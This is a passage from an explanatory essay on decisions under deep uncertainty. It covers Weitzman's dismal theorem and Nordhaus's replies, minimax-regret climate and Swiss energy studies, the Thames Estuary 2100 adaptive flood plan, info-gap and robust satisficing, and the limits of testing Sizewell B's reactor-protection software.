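Weitzman therefore adds a floor D, the level of consumption at which people die or civilisation ends. He derives it from λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. If λ is 100 times annual consumption, a person would accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying in return for an extra 10 per cent of a year's consumption. The floor is

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)),

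which is 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. The dismal theorem, in his formal version, is that E[M] rises without limit as λ does, whatever the values of n and k.

An example of his shows how much depends on λ. If a catastrophe has probability p and reduces consumption to the floor, and η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is pλ/(1 + pλ). He works this out for a probability of 0.5 per cent and a λ of 1,000, and gets 83 per cent. Other values give very different answers:

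| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Worth paying if p is 0.5% | Worth paying if p is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

Only the product of p and λ matters, just as the hospital's choice of drug depended on the product of a weight and a worst surprise. Studies of how people value their own safety suggest a λ of about 100 for one human life. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for civilisation, and hopes at best to estimate it to within a factor of ten. In the table, a tenfold increase in λ can raise the share of the world's consumption given up from a third to five sixths.

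With thin tails the floor would hardly matter, because consumption near it would be too improbable to affect the total. With fat tails an analyst can always replace infinity with a finite number, but that number depends on a cut-off that nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman still thinks some imaginable catastrophes deserve more concern than others. Asteroid orbits and past collisions give us good evidence about large impacts, and he puts the chance of one in the next two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of his figure for a climate cataclysm.

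### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models combining the economy and the climate, accepts the mathematics but thinks it seldom applies. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and his 2010 paper showed that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a. Each halving of c divides the probability by 2^a and multiplies the value of an extra unit by 2^η, so the expected value is finite whenever a is greater than η. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any of these because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption.

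Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for falls of at least 15 per cent and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls above 70 per cent. He took 3 as representative and concluded that the expectation would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold should be 3, because he estimated a from cumulative probabilities but used the condition for a probability density. His conclusion probably holds for ordinary disasters, but for the worst ones the estimate of 2.4 is uncomfortably close to Weitzman's η of 2. The data also cover only national collapses, mostly from wars and commodity shocks, during which other countries could still trade and send aid.

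Nordhaus also argues that physical evidence limits climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice cores record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation between the two overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, and so gives an upper bound. He would cut off the distribution at about 12°C. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, since nobody knows what such warming would do. Suppose two formulas both give a loss of 2 per cent of consumption for 2.5°C of warming. At 20°C, the loss is 57 per cent if consumption is multiplied by 1/(1 + γT²), the usual form, and 73 per cent if it is multiplied by exp(−γT²), Weitzman's preferred form, and we couldn't tell from any observation which is closer to the truth.

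Nordhaus's strongest objection is to treating extinction as infinitely bad. If it were, spending $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid would be worthwhile whether the chance of an impact was one in a million or one in 10^1,000,000, and nobody believes that. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. If utility can fall by at most B, a catastrophe of probability p reduces expected utility by at most pB, so the expected loss is finite whatever the shape of the tail.

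This seems right, but somebody must still choose B. Weitzman's floor already bounds utility, and the table shows how much the answer can still change. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough either. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* shows that some standard results about combining individual welfare lead society to treat catastrophes as infinitely bad even when each individual's utility is bounded. It proposes a different measure of social welfare that gives less weight to catastrophes that change the size of the population. Modellers sometimes impose a bound in their computations. In one model that Cai describes, he and his colleagues replaced bell-curve shocks to economic growth with bounded ones, which keeps the expectations finite.

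### When every policy leaves some chance of catastrophe

Suppose we set no limit on how large a loss can be. If a strict climate policy leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of an infinite expected loss and a lax one leaves a 1-in-10 chance, both have an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility then can't rank them, even though the strict policy makes catastrophe a hundred times less likely. Maximin can't either, because both have an unlimited worst loss.

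One option is to compare the two policies state by state and average the differences. Nordhaus similarly argues that the best policy depends on how outcomes change as the policy changes. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect the choice. Minimax regret also compares policies within each state, so it succeeds and fails in much the same cases as this method. The table assumes that any gap between the policies in the catastrophes is unlimited and has an infinite average.

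| In the catastrophes | Expected utility or maximin | Average difference | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies are equally bad | No ranking | Other outcomes decide | Other outcomes decide |
| The strict policy is always less bad | No ranking | Strict policy | Strict policy |
| Each policy is worse in some of them | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

The last row is realistic. Weitzman asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power or geoengineering, and admits he doesn't know. Suppose governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying would leave them better off if climate sensitivity is very high, and worse off if the particles had a disastrous side effect. If neither loss has a limit, the average difference between spraying and not spraying is infinity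 minus infinity, which is undefined, so even knowing the probabilities doesn't settle the choice.

### One hundred climate models

Economists who rank emission policies by regret work with finite lists of models, so they always get an answer. Cai describes a 2012 study by Terrence Iverson that applied minimax regret to one climate-economy model, varying climate sensitivity, the damage from warming and the weight on the environment against economic growth. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used 100 models. They built them by combining:

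- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions without new climate policy;
- two climate models;
- two assumptions about when countries can start removing more carbon dioxide than they emit, after 2050 or after 2100;
- five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

For each model, they found the path of emission cuts up to 2300 that gave the highest expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in each of the 100 models, measuring each path's regret relative to the path designed for that model.

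The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and net-negative emissions afterwards. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths reach net zero after 2050, and 30 per cent after 2100. Across the 100 models, peak warming under the chosen path averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across every combination of path and model, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. Minimax regret favours a cautious path because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much leads to four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is fifteen times as high.

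Rennels and colleagues also computed the path that maximises average welfare when all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They attribute the difference to regret aversion, but another of their results casts doubt on this: the candidate with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Average regret is the average welfare of the best paths, which is fixed, minus the average welfare of the chosen path. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights, so the two calculations should agree. They probably differ because the regret rankings covered only the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, whereas the equal-weight calculation could choose any path. A compromise path might have a lower maximum regret than any candidate, and it might cut emissions more slowly.

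Adding a decoy path can't raise the regret of the paths already on the list, because the list already includes the best path for each model.

The choice of models matters more. As with the British capacity target, extreme cases decide the result, and most of them here involve one of the five damage estimates. Four of the estimates assume that warming reduces output in the year it happens. The fifth, which Burke, Hsiang and Miguel published in 2015, assumes that it slows economic growth. If warming lowers each year's output by 1 per cent, the loss is still 1 per cent after a century, but if it lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, output ends up about 39 per cent lower. Nearly all the combinations with the highest regret are ones in which warming does slow growth, and economists disagree about whether it does.

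Even that estimate needed a cut-off, because over centuries it gives cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia gains of thousands of times their output. Rennels and colleagues limited the gains to 500 per cent, where earlier work had used 100 per cent. The list has five damage estimates but only two sets of abatement costs, which come from the same model and differ mainly in when net removal becomes possible. It may not include a model in which fast cuts are ruinously expensive, which would add to the regret of cutting quickly. Rennels and colleagues say that few suitable cost models exist. They found that a higher discount rate generally slows the cuts but leaves the main result unchanged. None of their paths responds to new evidence, as a real policy could.

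How the study handles uncertainty inside each model matters at least as much for Weitzman's worry. The researchers ran each model with many possible values of climate sensitivity and other parameters, and averaged the results before calculating any regret. If a slow path in one model costs nothing extra in 99 per cent of runs and 1,000 in the other 1 per cent, its regret enters the ranking as 10. It would be 1,000 if those bad runs counted as a separate state. The published temperatures are also averages across runs, so warming under the chosen path could exceed 2.6°C. Minimax regret here guards against choosing the wrong model, but the averaging weights the fat tail of climate sensitivity only by its probability.

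### Three energy strategies for Switzerland

Different ways of summarising regret can also favour different plans. Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, modelled Switzerland's route to net-zero emissions by 2050 in 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios vary in population, economic growth, technology costs, import costs, the climate, how environmentally friendly people's behaviour is, and the weather. The researchers found the cheapest route in each scenario, grouped the results, and picked three contrasting strategies:

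- **Gas and removal** keeps most gas boilers in homes and offsets their emissions by capturing carbon dioxide and exporting it for storage.
- **Early electrification** builds solar power in the Alps from 2035 and moves most homes to heat pumps by 2045.
- **Late switch** follows the gas strategy until 2040 and then electrifies by 2050.

They applied each strategy in every scenario and measured regret as the extra cost over the cheapest route in that scenario. Conditional value-at-risk, which earlier was the average of the worst payoffs, is here the average of the highest 10 per cent of regrets.

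| Regret, in billions of Swiss francs | Gas and removal | Early electrification | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **2.43** | 3.21 | 2.97 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 6.30 | 6.62 | **5.46** |
| Maximum | 13.08 | **8.60** | 11.60 |
| Share of scenarios in which it has the lowest regret | 54% | 39% | 7% |

A different strategy is best in each of the first three rows. The late switch is seldom the best, but it does reasonably well in most of the bad scenarios. Early electrification costs 0.78 billion more than the gas strategy on average and lowers the maximum regret by 4.48 billion. A government that ranked the strategies by a weighted average of mean and maximum regret would choose early electrification if it gave the maximum a weight of at least about 15 per cent.

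The first two measures need probabilities, and Wiest and colleagues supply them by weighting all 1,000 scenarios equally, although they say the true distribution is unknown. Maximum regret doesn't need probabilities, but it depends on the single worst scenario for each strategy, and a larger sample might contain a worse one. None of the scenarios includes a sudden shock such as a halt to energy imports. Even the largest regret in the table is modest, at under 3 per cent of the transition's average total cost of 505 billion francs.

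Technology costs affect the comparison most. From the cheapest fifth of scenarios to the most expensive fifth, the average regret of early electrification rises from 1.9 to 5.6 billion francs, while that of the gas strategy falls from 4.3 to 1.7 billion. The gas strategy's low average also depends on assumptions that are the same in every scenario. The model leaves out the cost of maintaining the gas grid and assumes Switzerland can export unlimited carbon dioxide at 100 francs a tonne, although the transport and storage network doesn't exist yet. In the central scenario, either raising that price to 150 francs or making heat pumps 10 per cent cheaper is enough to remove gas boilers from homes by 2050. Changing these assumptions could alter the figures for all three strategies, so they are worth checking before choosing between average and maximum regret.

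## Flood defence in the Thames Estuary

The Swiss researchers fixed each strategy in advance up to 2050, but a real government can change course when it learns that heat pumps have become cheap. Planners in the Thames Estuary have built this flexibility into London's flood defences. They had no agreed probabilities for how far the sea level would rise, and they chose not to commit to a single plan for the whole century.

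The estuary's flood defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates in east London that closes when a dangerously high tide is coming. The defences benefit 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency, which oversees flood defence in England, began the Thames Estuary 2100 project in 2002.

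The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) put the likely rise in sea level over a century at 20 to 90 centimetres. Melting polar ice might bring the total to 2 metres, which the agency thought highly unlikely, though it gave no probability. Storm surges could also grow. Research with the Met Office and others lowered the worst-case rise in the highest water levels from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres.

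The agency used the 2.7-metre figure to test whether each option would still work, but took its building dates from the government's standard projections instead. Building at once for the end of the century would have been expensive and environmentally damaging, and might have produced a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly. Once the extreme scenario was lowered to 2.7 metres, the agency could drop the most drastic option, a barrage that shuts out the tide altogether. The scenario only helped to determine which options stayed open, whereas the extreme scenarios in the electricity auctions determine how much the country buys.

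### Thresholds and decision dates

The general method is called adaptive pathways. For each measure, planners work out the threshold, meaning the conditions in which it stops being adequate, and which measures could replace it. A pathway is one possible sequence of these measures. Because construction takes years, planners also work backwards from each threshold to the date by which someone must choose the next measure.

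Downstream of the Barrier, only the walls hold back storm tides. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives a threshold for raising them, based on the water level at Southend that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. The walls need to be higher once that level passes 5.24 metres above the national survey datum.

The walls upstream of the Thames Barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the Barrier closes when a tide would spill over them, so it must close more often as the sea rises. Brand and Haigh, whose team simulates future closures, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because engineers need time for maintenance. Raising the upstream walls lets the Barrier stay open for higher tides, so it closes less often.

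If the sea rises faster than expected, the dates move forward but the required heights stay the same. The agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* give the revised dates:

| Step | Why it is needed | Date in the 2012 plan | Revised date |
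|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 30 to 60 cm | Storm tides would go over them | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | The Barrier would close too often | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | Design and construction take decades | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | The Barrier no longer stops the worst storm tides | 2070 | 2070 |
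| Add locks and a second set of gates | The river must close on many ordinary high tides | After 2135 | 2120 |

The 2012 plan estimated costs of £1.5 billion up to 2034, £1.8 billion from 2035 to 2049 and £6 billion to £7 billion for the rest of the century, before inflation. JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* gives a later total of more than £15 billion over 100 years. The two leading options in 2012 were to improve the existing Barrier and to build a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. Both required the same work until 2070, so the agency could start without choosing between them.

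The decision date moved to 2040 because planning and approval would take longer than the agency had allowed, not because of sea-level rise. On the new estimate, if the agency had waited until 2050 to decide, the barrier would have been about ten years late. An adaptive plan can therefore fail because planners misjudge how fast they can act, even if they forecast the sea level correctly.

The review also found that several options now had similar costs and benefits, including a new barrier at Gravesend Reach and the use of marshes to store flood water. This gives the decision to wait only limited support, because if the options are nearly equal, choosing one in 2012 would have done little harm. Waiting helps if one of them proves clearly better by 2040. Until then, the agency needs rights to land for all of them in an area where demand for land is very high, and foundations strong enough for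 higher walls cost more at the start.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Planners also need to know what to watch for, and robust decision making can help them find out. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at the American research organisation RAND around 2000. It uses a computer to simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, whereas traditional scenario planning compares two or three stories about the future. An algorithm then searches for what the failures have in common.

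Suppose planners simulate a new barrier in 1,000 futures and it fails in 100. In 90 of the failures, the sea rises by more than 12 millimetres a year and construction runs more than ten years late, while hardly any of the successes combine the two. The planners then know that fast rise and delay are dangerous mainly in combination. They can add a plan that secures land early and run the simulations again. The 10 per cent failure rate isn't a probability, because the planners chose the futures to cover the range of possibilities, whatever their likelihood.

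*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. A search algorithm picked 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent a range too large to simulate in full. The researchers identified the five assumptions that mattered most, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in each future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it. Finally, the researchers searched the full range for counterexamples.

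Lempert and colleagues say the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, but doesn't determine the best strategy. Nobody knows yet whether it leads to better long-term decisions, because it is only about 25 years old and many of the policies it is meant for will take longer than that to show results.

### How wrong can an estimate be?

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and a requirement. The planner asks how far the truth could be from the estimate before each plan misses the requirement, and picks the plan with the largest margin. If ũ is the estimate, C(q, u) the cost of plan q when the truth is u, and r the most the planner is willing to spend, then

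robustness of q = the largest α such that C(q, u) ≤ r for every u within α of ũ.

Suppose the estimated rise in sea level is 0.5 metres. Raising walls costs £2 billion plus £4 billion for each metre of rise, and a new barrier costs £5 billion plus £1 billion for each metre. If the estimate is right, the walls cost £4 billion and the barrier £5.5 billion. Their margins depend on the spending limit:

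| Spending limit | Margin for the walls | Margin for the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| £5.6 billion | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| £6 billion | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| £7 billion | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |

With a limit of £7 billion, for example, the walls are affordable up to a rise of 1.25 metres and the barrier up to 2 metres. Subtracting the estimated rise from each figure gives that option's margin. The barrier is more robust if the spending limit is above £6 billion, and the walls are more robust if it is lower.

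The mathematician Sniedovich (2007) proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from earlier theories. In the maximin version, the planner names a plan and a margin α, and receives a payoff of α if the plan meets the requirement everywhere within that margin and zero otherwise. With the £7 billion limit, the worst payoff for the barrier is 1.5 if the planner names a margin of 1.5 metres, but zero if the planner names 1.6 metres. The plan and margin with the highest worst payoff are the info-gap choice.

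Sniedovich's more serious criticism is that this maximin is local, because it examines only values near the estimate. Suppose a rise of more than 2.2 metres would overwhelm the barrier and flood the city. The barrier's margin is 1.5 metres whether the flood costs £10 billion or £1,000 billion, because the calculation stops at the first point where the plan misses its requirement. He proves that adding possibilities beyond that point never changes the answer, so the method can't protect anyone against surprises far from the estimate.

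The result can also depend heavily on the estimate. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides a sum between two assets and requires a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 per cent into the first asset. If they are 14 and 16, the figure is 40 per cent, and as the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, it rises from zero to 100 per cent. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor by definition, and *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, on Sniedovich's website, concludes that results based on a "wild guess" are wild guesses too.

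*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes Ben-Haim's reply that info-gap "is not a worst-case analysis". He argues that there may be a worst case, but nobody can know what it is, and a policy shouldn't rest on guesses about it. A planner using info-gap never has to specify how wrong the model is. Ben-Haim adds that info-gap and worst-case analysis sometimes agree and sometimes differ.

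The flood example supports the reply to Sniedovich on what the planner must supply. A planner minimising the largest cost has to know whether the rise could exceed 1 metre, because the walls are cheaper below that level and the barrier is cheaper above it. A planner using info-gap with a £7 billion budget chooses the barrier without answering that question. Sniedovich is still right about the mathematics, and the reply doesn't address his point about distant surprises. A margin of 1.5 metres also means little without an estimate of how large an error is plausible. Here the margin covers a total rise of 2 metres, which happens to be the Environment Agency's extreme figure, but the planner needs an extreme scenario to know that the margin is reassuring.

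### Good enough in most futures

Info-gap and robust decision making share the idea of robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it as asking what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing on philosophical grounds. They first argue against relying on a best guess, because a policy that is best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Multiple-prior maximin avoids this problem but judges each policy only by its least favourable set of probabilities, and the corresponding version of Hurwicz weighting uses only the least and most favourable sets. If two policies do about equally well at these extremes and one does much better in between, a tiny difference at an extreme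 can still settle the choice. Robust satisficing also takes the cases in between into account.

They also explain why planners should count the futures in which a policy is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Suppose a new barrier is the best option in 60 of 100 futures and higher walls are best in the other 40. If planners list the barrier as two options, one at Long Reach and one at Gravesend Reach, each might be best in 30 futures, and the walls would rank first with 40, just as two similar candidates can split the vote in an election. Approval voting avoids this by letting people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Similarly, if planners count the futures in which each policy is good enough, the same future can count towards both barriers.

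The argument requires a fixed standard of what is acceptable. Lempert and colleagues usually define a robust strategy as one with small regret, without saying how small. Adding a new option can also raise the regret of the old ones, as the decoys did in the electricity examples. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every option would have zero regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

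When a rule uses a fixed standard, the decision can depend entirely on where that standard is set. In the flood example, raising the spending limit from £5.6 billion to £7 billion reverses the choice, although nothing about the sea or the defences has changed. Counting how often a plan meets the standard also ignores the size of its failures. A plan that lets in a few centimetres of water and one that floods the whole city both count as failures, and a plan that would halve the deaths in some disaster scores no better if the result is still unacceptable. If every plan meets the standard in every future, or none does in any, the rule cannot rank them.

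On the Thames, the standard came largely from a cost-benefit analysis. The Environment Agency found that the value of central London justified raising its protection from a 1-in-1,000-year flood to a 1-in-10,000-year one. In the outer marshes, where there are few buildings, it will keep the walls at their present height and accept more flooding. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but it makes robust satisficing depend on cost-benefit analysis, which it was supposed to make less important.

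Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that saying a plan succeeds in "more" futures requires some way of measuring how many there are, and that this measure behaves much like a set of equal probabilities. If walls work best when the sea rises slowly and a barrier when it rises fast, an analyst who simulates twice as many slow futures as fast ones has favoured the walls. When the rule counts sets of probabilities, its defenders can answer that none of these sets need be the true one, so counting them doesn't assign probabilities to them. They can't give that answer when the rule counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that some voting method without a threshold might be better still.

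### When waiting works

Suppose a city can build a barrier now for £7 billion, rule one out for good, or wait. Waiting costs an extra £1 billion for land and stronger foundations. Higher walls cost £2 billion and are enough if the sea rises slowly. A flood costs £50 billion.

| Cost, in £ billions | Slow rise | Fast rise, with warning | Fast rise, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 7 | 7 | 7 |
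| Wait and revise | 3 | 8 | 51 |
| Never build | 2 | 50 | 50 |

If the city can count on a warning, the last column can be ignored. Minimising the largest cost then favours building now, which costs at most 7, while waiting could cost 8. Minimax regret favours waiting, because the largest regret is 1 from waiting and 5 from building now. Discounting future spending strengthens the case for waiting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, £7 billion spent in 30 years' time is worth £2.9 billion today, so waiting also has the lower largest cost.

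If the sea might rise fast without warning, the largest regret from waiting jumps to 44, and both rules favour building now. Under expected value, the choice depends on how likely such a rise is. If a slow rise is 80 per cent likely, waiting is better, before any discounting, as long as the chance of a fast rise without warning is below 7 per cent. If the city could never recover from the flood and the loss were £500 billion, that chance would have to be below 0.6 per cent. Waiting is attractive when the investment is hard to undo, but that advantage shrinks considerably if the first failure would also be hard to undo.

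A trigger gives less warning when the sea rises faster. The 2012 plan put the current rise at about 3 millimetres a year. At that rate, if a barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, officials must decide to build it when the sea is still 9 centimetres below the critical level. If the rise accelerated to 20 millimetres a year, the sea would rise those 9 centimetres in four and a half years. Officials would have to decide when it was still 60 centimetres below the critical level, and earlier still if they checked the figures only every five years. Securing land and preparing designs beforehand shortens the delay, so the city can wait longer before deciding to build.

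The agency can adjust its plan as the average sea level slowly rises, but this doesn't help against a storm surge, which can arrive within days of the first forecast. The walls and the Barrier must already be high enough when the surge arrives.

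## Reactor protection at Sizewell B: a simple system beside complex software

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to work the first time an emergency occurs. It compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when they fall outside them. Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, has two such systems, and either can trip the reactor on its own. The plant has generated electricity since February 1995 and may run until 2055, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025).

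*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that the primary system runs on computers with about 100,000 lines of code. Besides tripping the reactor, much of that code tests the hardware and manages the spare equipment. The secondary system does much less and is hardwired, so it doesn't depend on software. According to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992), the primary covers every fault in the plant's design basis, which is the list of faults that the designers must protect against. A minister told Parliament that the secondary covers only "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

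So the designers installed both an opaque system and a simpler one that people could check thoroughly, and the regulator had to decide how much weight to give each.

### What the regulator would accept

Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to trip the reactor when it should. The two systems together needed a figure of 1 in 10 million, according to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. This figure typically came from multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by an official study group, gives the same figures.

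Each system has four parallel channels and acts when two of them signal it to. This protects very well against worn-out parts. If each channel independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down, three or more would break down together about 4 times in a million. But the primary's four channels run identical copies of the software, so a design fault that defeats one can defeat them all. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that shared failures, not random ones, limited the reliability claimed for both systems.

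The regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had no accepted method for calculating how often such software would fail. It applied a "special case procedure", which two of its inspectors described in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992). According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the operator had to demonstrate excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product before the inspectorate would consent to the software's use.

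According to Littlewood and colleagues, the inspectorate judged in 1991 that software meeting every part of the procedure could be considered to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. It thought no practicable evidence would support a figure below 1 in 100,000. Any shortfall against the procedure would weaken the 1-in-10,000 claim, but the requirement was only 1 in 1,000, which left a margin for this. These figures were expert judgements about the quality of the evidence, not measured failure rates.

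A second computer system might seem an obvious backup. If two teams wrote separate programs, each failing once in 1,000 demands, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, each program fails on a tenth of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each program still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, yet they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence implies. In general,

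P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the two programs' chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when both find the same demands hard, and it is very difficult to measure. Littlewood and colleagues offer a rule of thumb from experiments: a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten.

This is why the justification for 1 in 10 million relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still considers 1 in 10,000 the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Where a plant needs greater reliability, ONR expects a simple hardware backup, although it will consider two different computer systems case by case. In its review of Rolls-Royce's small reactor design, ONR welcomed a hardwired backup in a higher safety class than the main reactor protection system.

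### Why testing runs out

Suppose the software fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below some figure, engineers need enough tests that software at that figure would pass them all no more than 1 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), or about 4.6/p.

The number of tests therefore grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. A test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes on average, which gives these times on a single test rig:

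| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 438 years |

To have a good chance of passing, the software must also be much more reliable than claimed. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through 4,603 tests without a failure, it can fail no more than about once in 44,000 demands. If it fails a test, the engineers must correct it and test the new version.

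The tests count only if they resemble real emergencies, in realistic proportions, and if someone can tell whether each response was correct. Even then, software that passes a test may fail on similar inputs, because one untested combination may trigger a fault. By contrast, an engineer who has loaded a bridge with 100 tonnes can be fairly sure that it will hold 99. Nobody can test every combination of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a system with 50 sensors, each giving one of 100 readings. At one combination a second, a full test would take more than 10^92 years.

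Aircraft need even higher reliability. The usual target is that each possible catastrophic failure should happen at most about once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this with a fleet of 100 aircraft that together fly about 10 million hours, where each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should never suffer any of them. Testing would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine, to show with 99 per cent confidence that a failure is this rare.

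In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. Models that extrapolate from the falling rate of faults found during development still need far too much testing. Using several programs at once requires evidence that they fail independently, and collecting that evidence would take impossibly long when failure rates are so low.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer could reasonably believe after a successful test. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should expect only about an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of a billion failure-free hours is then about one in a million. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of feasible length must have been nearly that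 confident before the test began.

These arguments concern what people can demonstrate before a system enters service. Software could still be that reliable, and some aircraft software has run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But that record doesn't exist yet when people decide whether to install the software, and it is only weak evidence about the next system.

Driverless cars pose the same problem. A maker would need about 460 million miles of driving without a fatal crash to show with 99 per cent confidence that its car has fewer than one per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. A software update partway through changes the design, so the earlier miles no longer count in full.

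### Starting from a few defensible beliefs

An assessor usually knows more than the test results, such as how carefully the developers worked and what an independent review found. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the tests, but it normally requires a complete prior for the failure probability, and hardly anyone could defend one. Researchers at City, University of London, have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the analyst finds the prior that fits them and gives the worst conclusion after the tests. This is multiple-prior maximin with a set of priors that someone has explicitly agreed to defend.

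Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the software will never fail, and says nothing about the other 10 per cent. Before any tests, the worst prior makes the software certain to fail if it is faulty, so the expected failure probability is 1 in 10. After n failure-free tests, software that always fails is out of the question. If faulty software fails with probability p, the expected failure probability becomes

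0.1 · p(1 − p)^n / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − p)^n].

A large p is now implausible and a very small one does little harm, so the worst value lies between them, at about 1.04/n. After 4,600 tests, this corresponds to software that fails once in about 4,400 demands, which would have had about a one-in-three chance of passing them all. The expected failure probability is then 0.039/n, or about 1 in 117,000.

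Different beliefs lead to very different results:

| What the assessor will defend | Before testing | After 4,600 tests | After 46,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that it never fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 1.17 million |
| 90% chance that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Nothing | Certain to fail | Almost certain to fail | Almost certain to fail |

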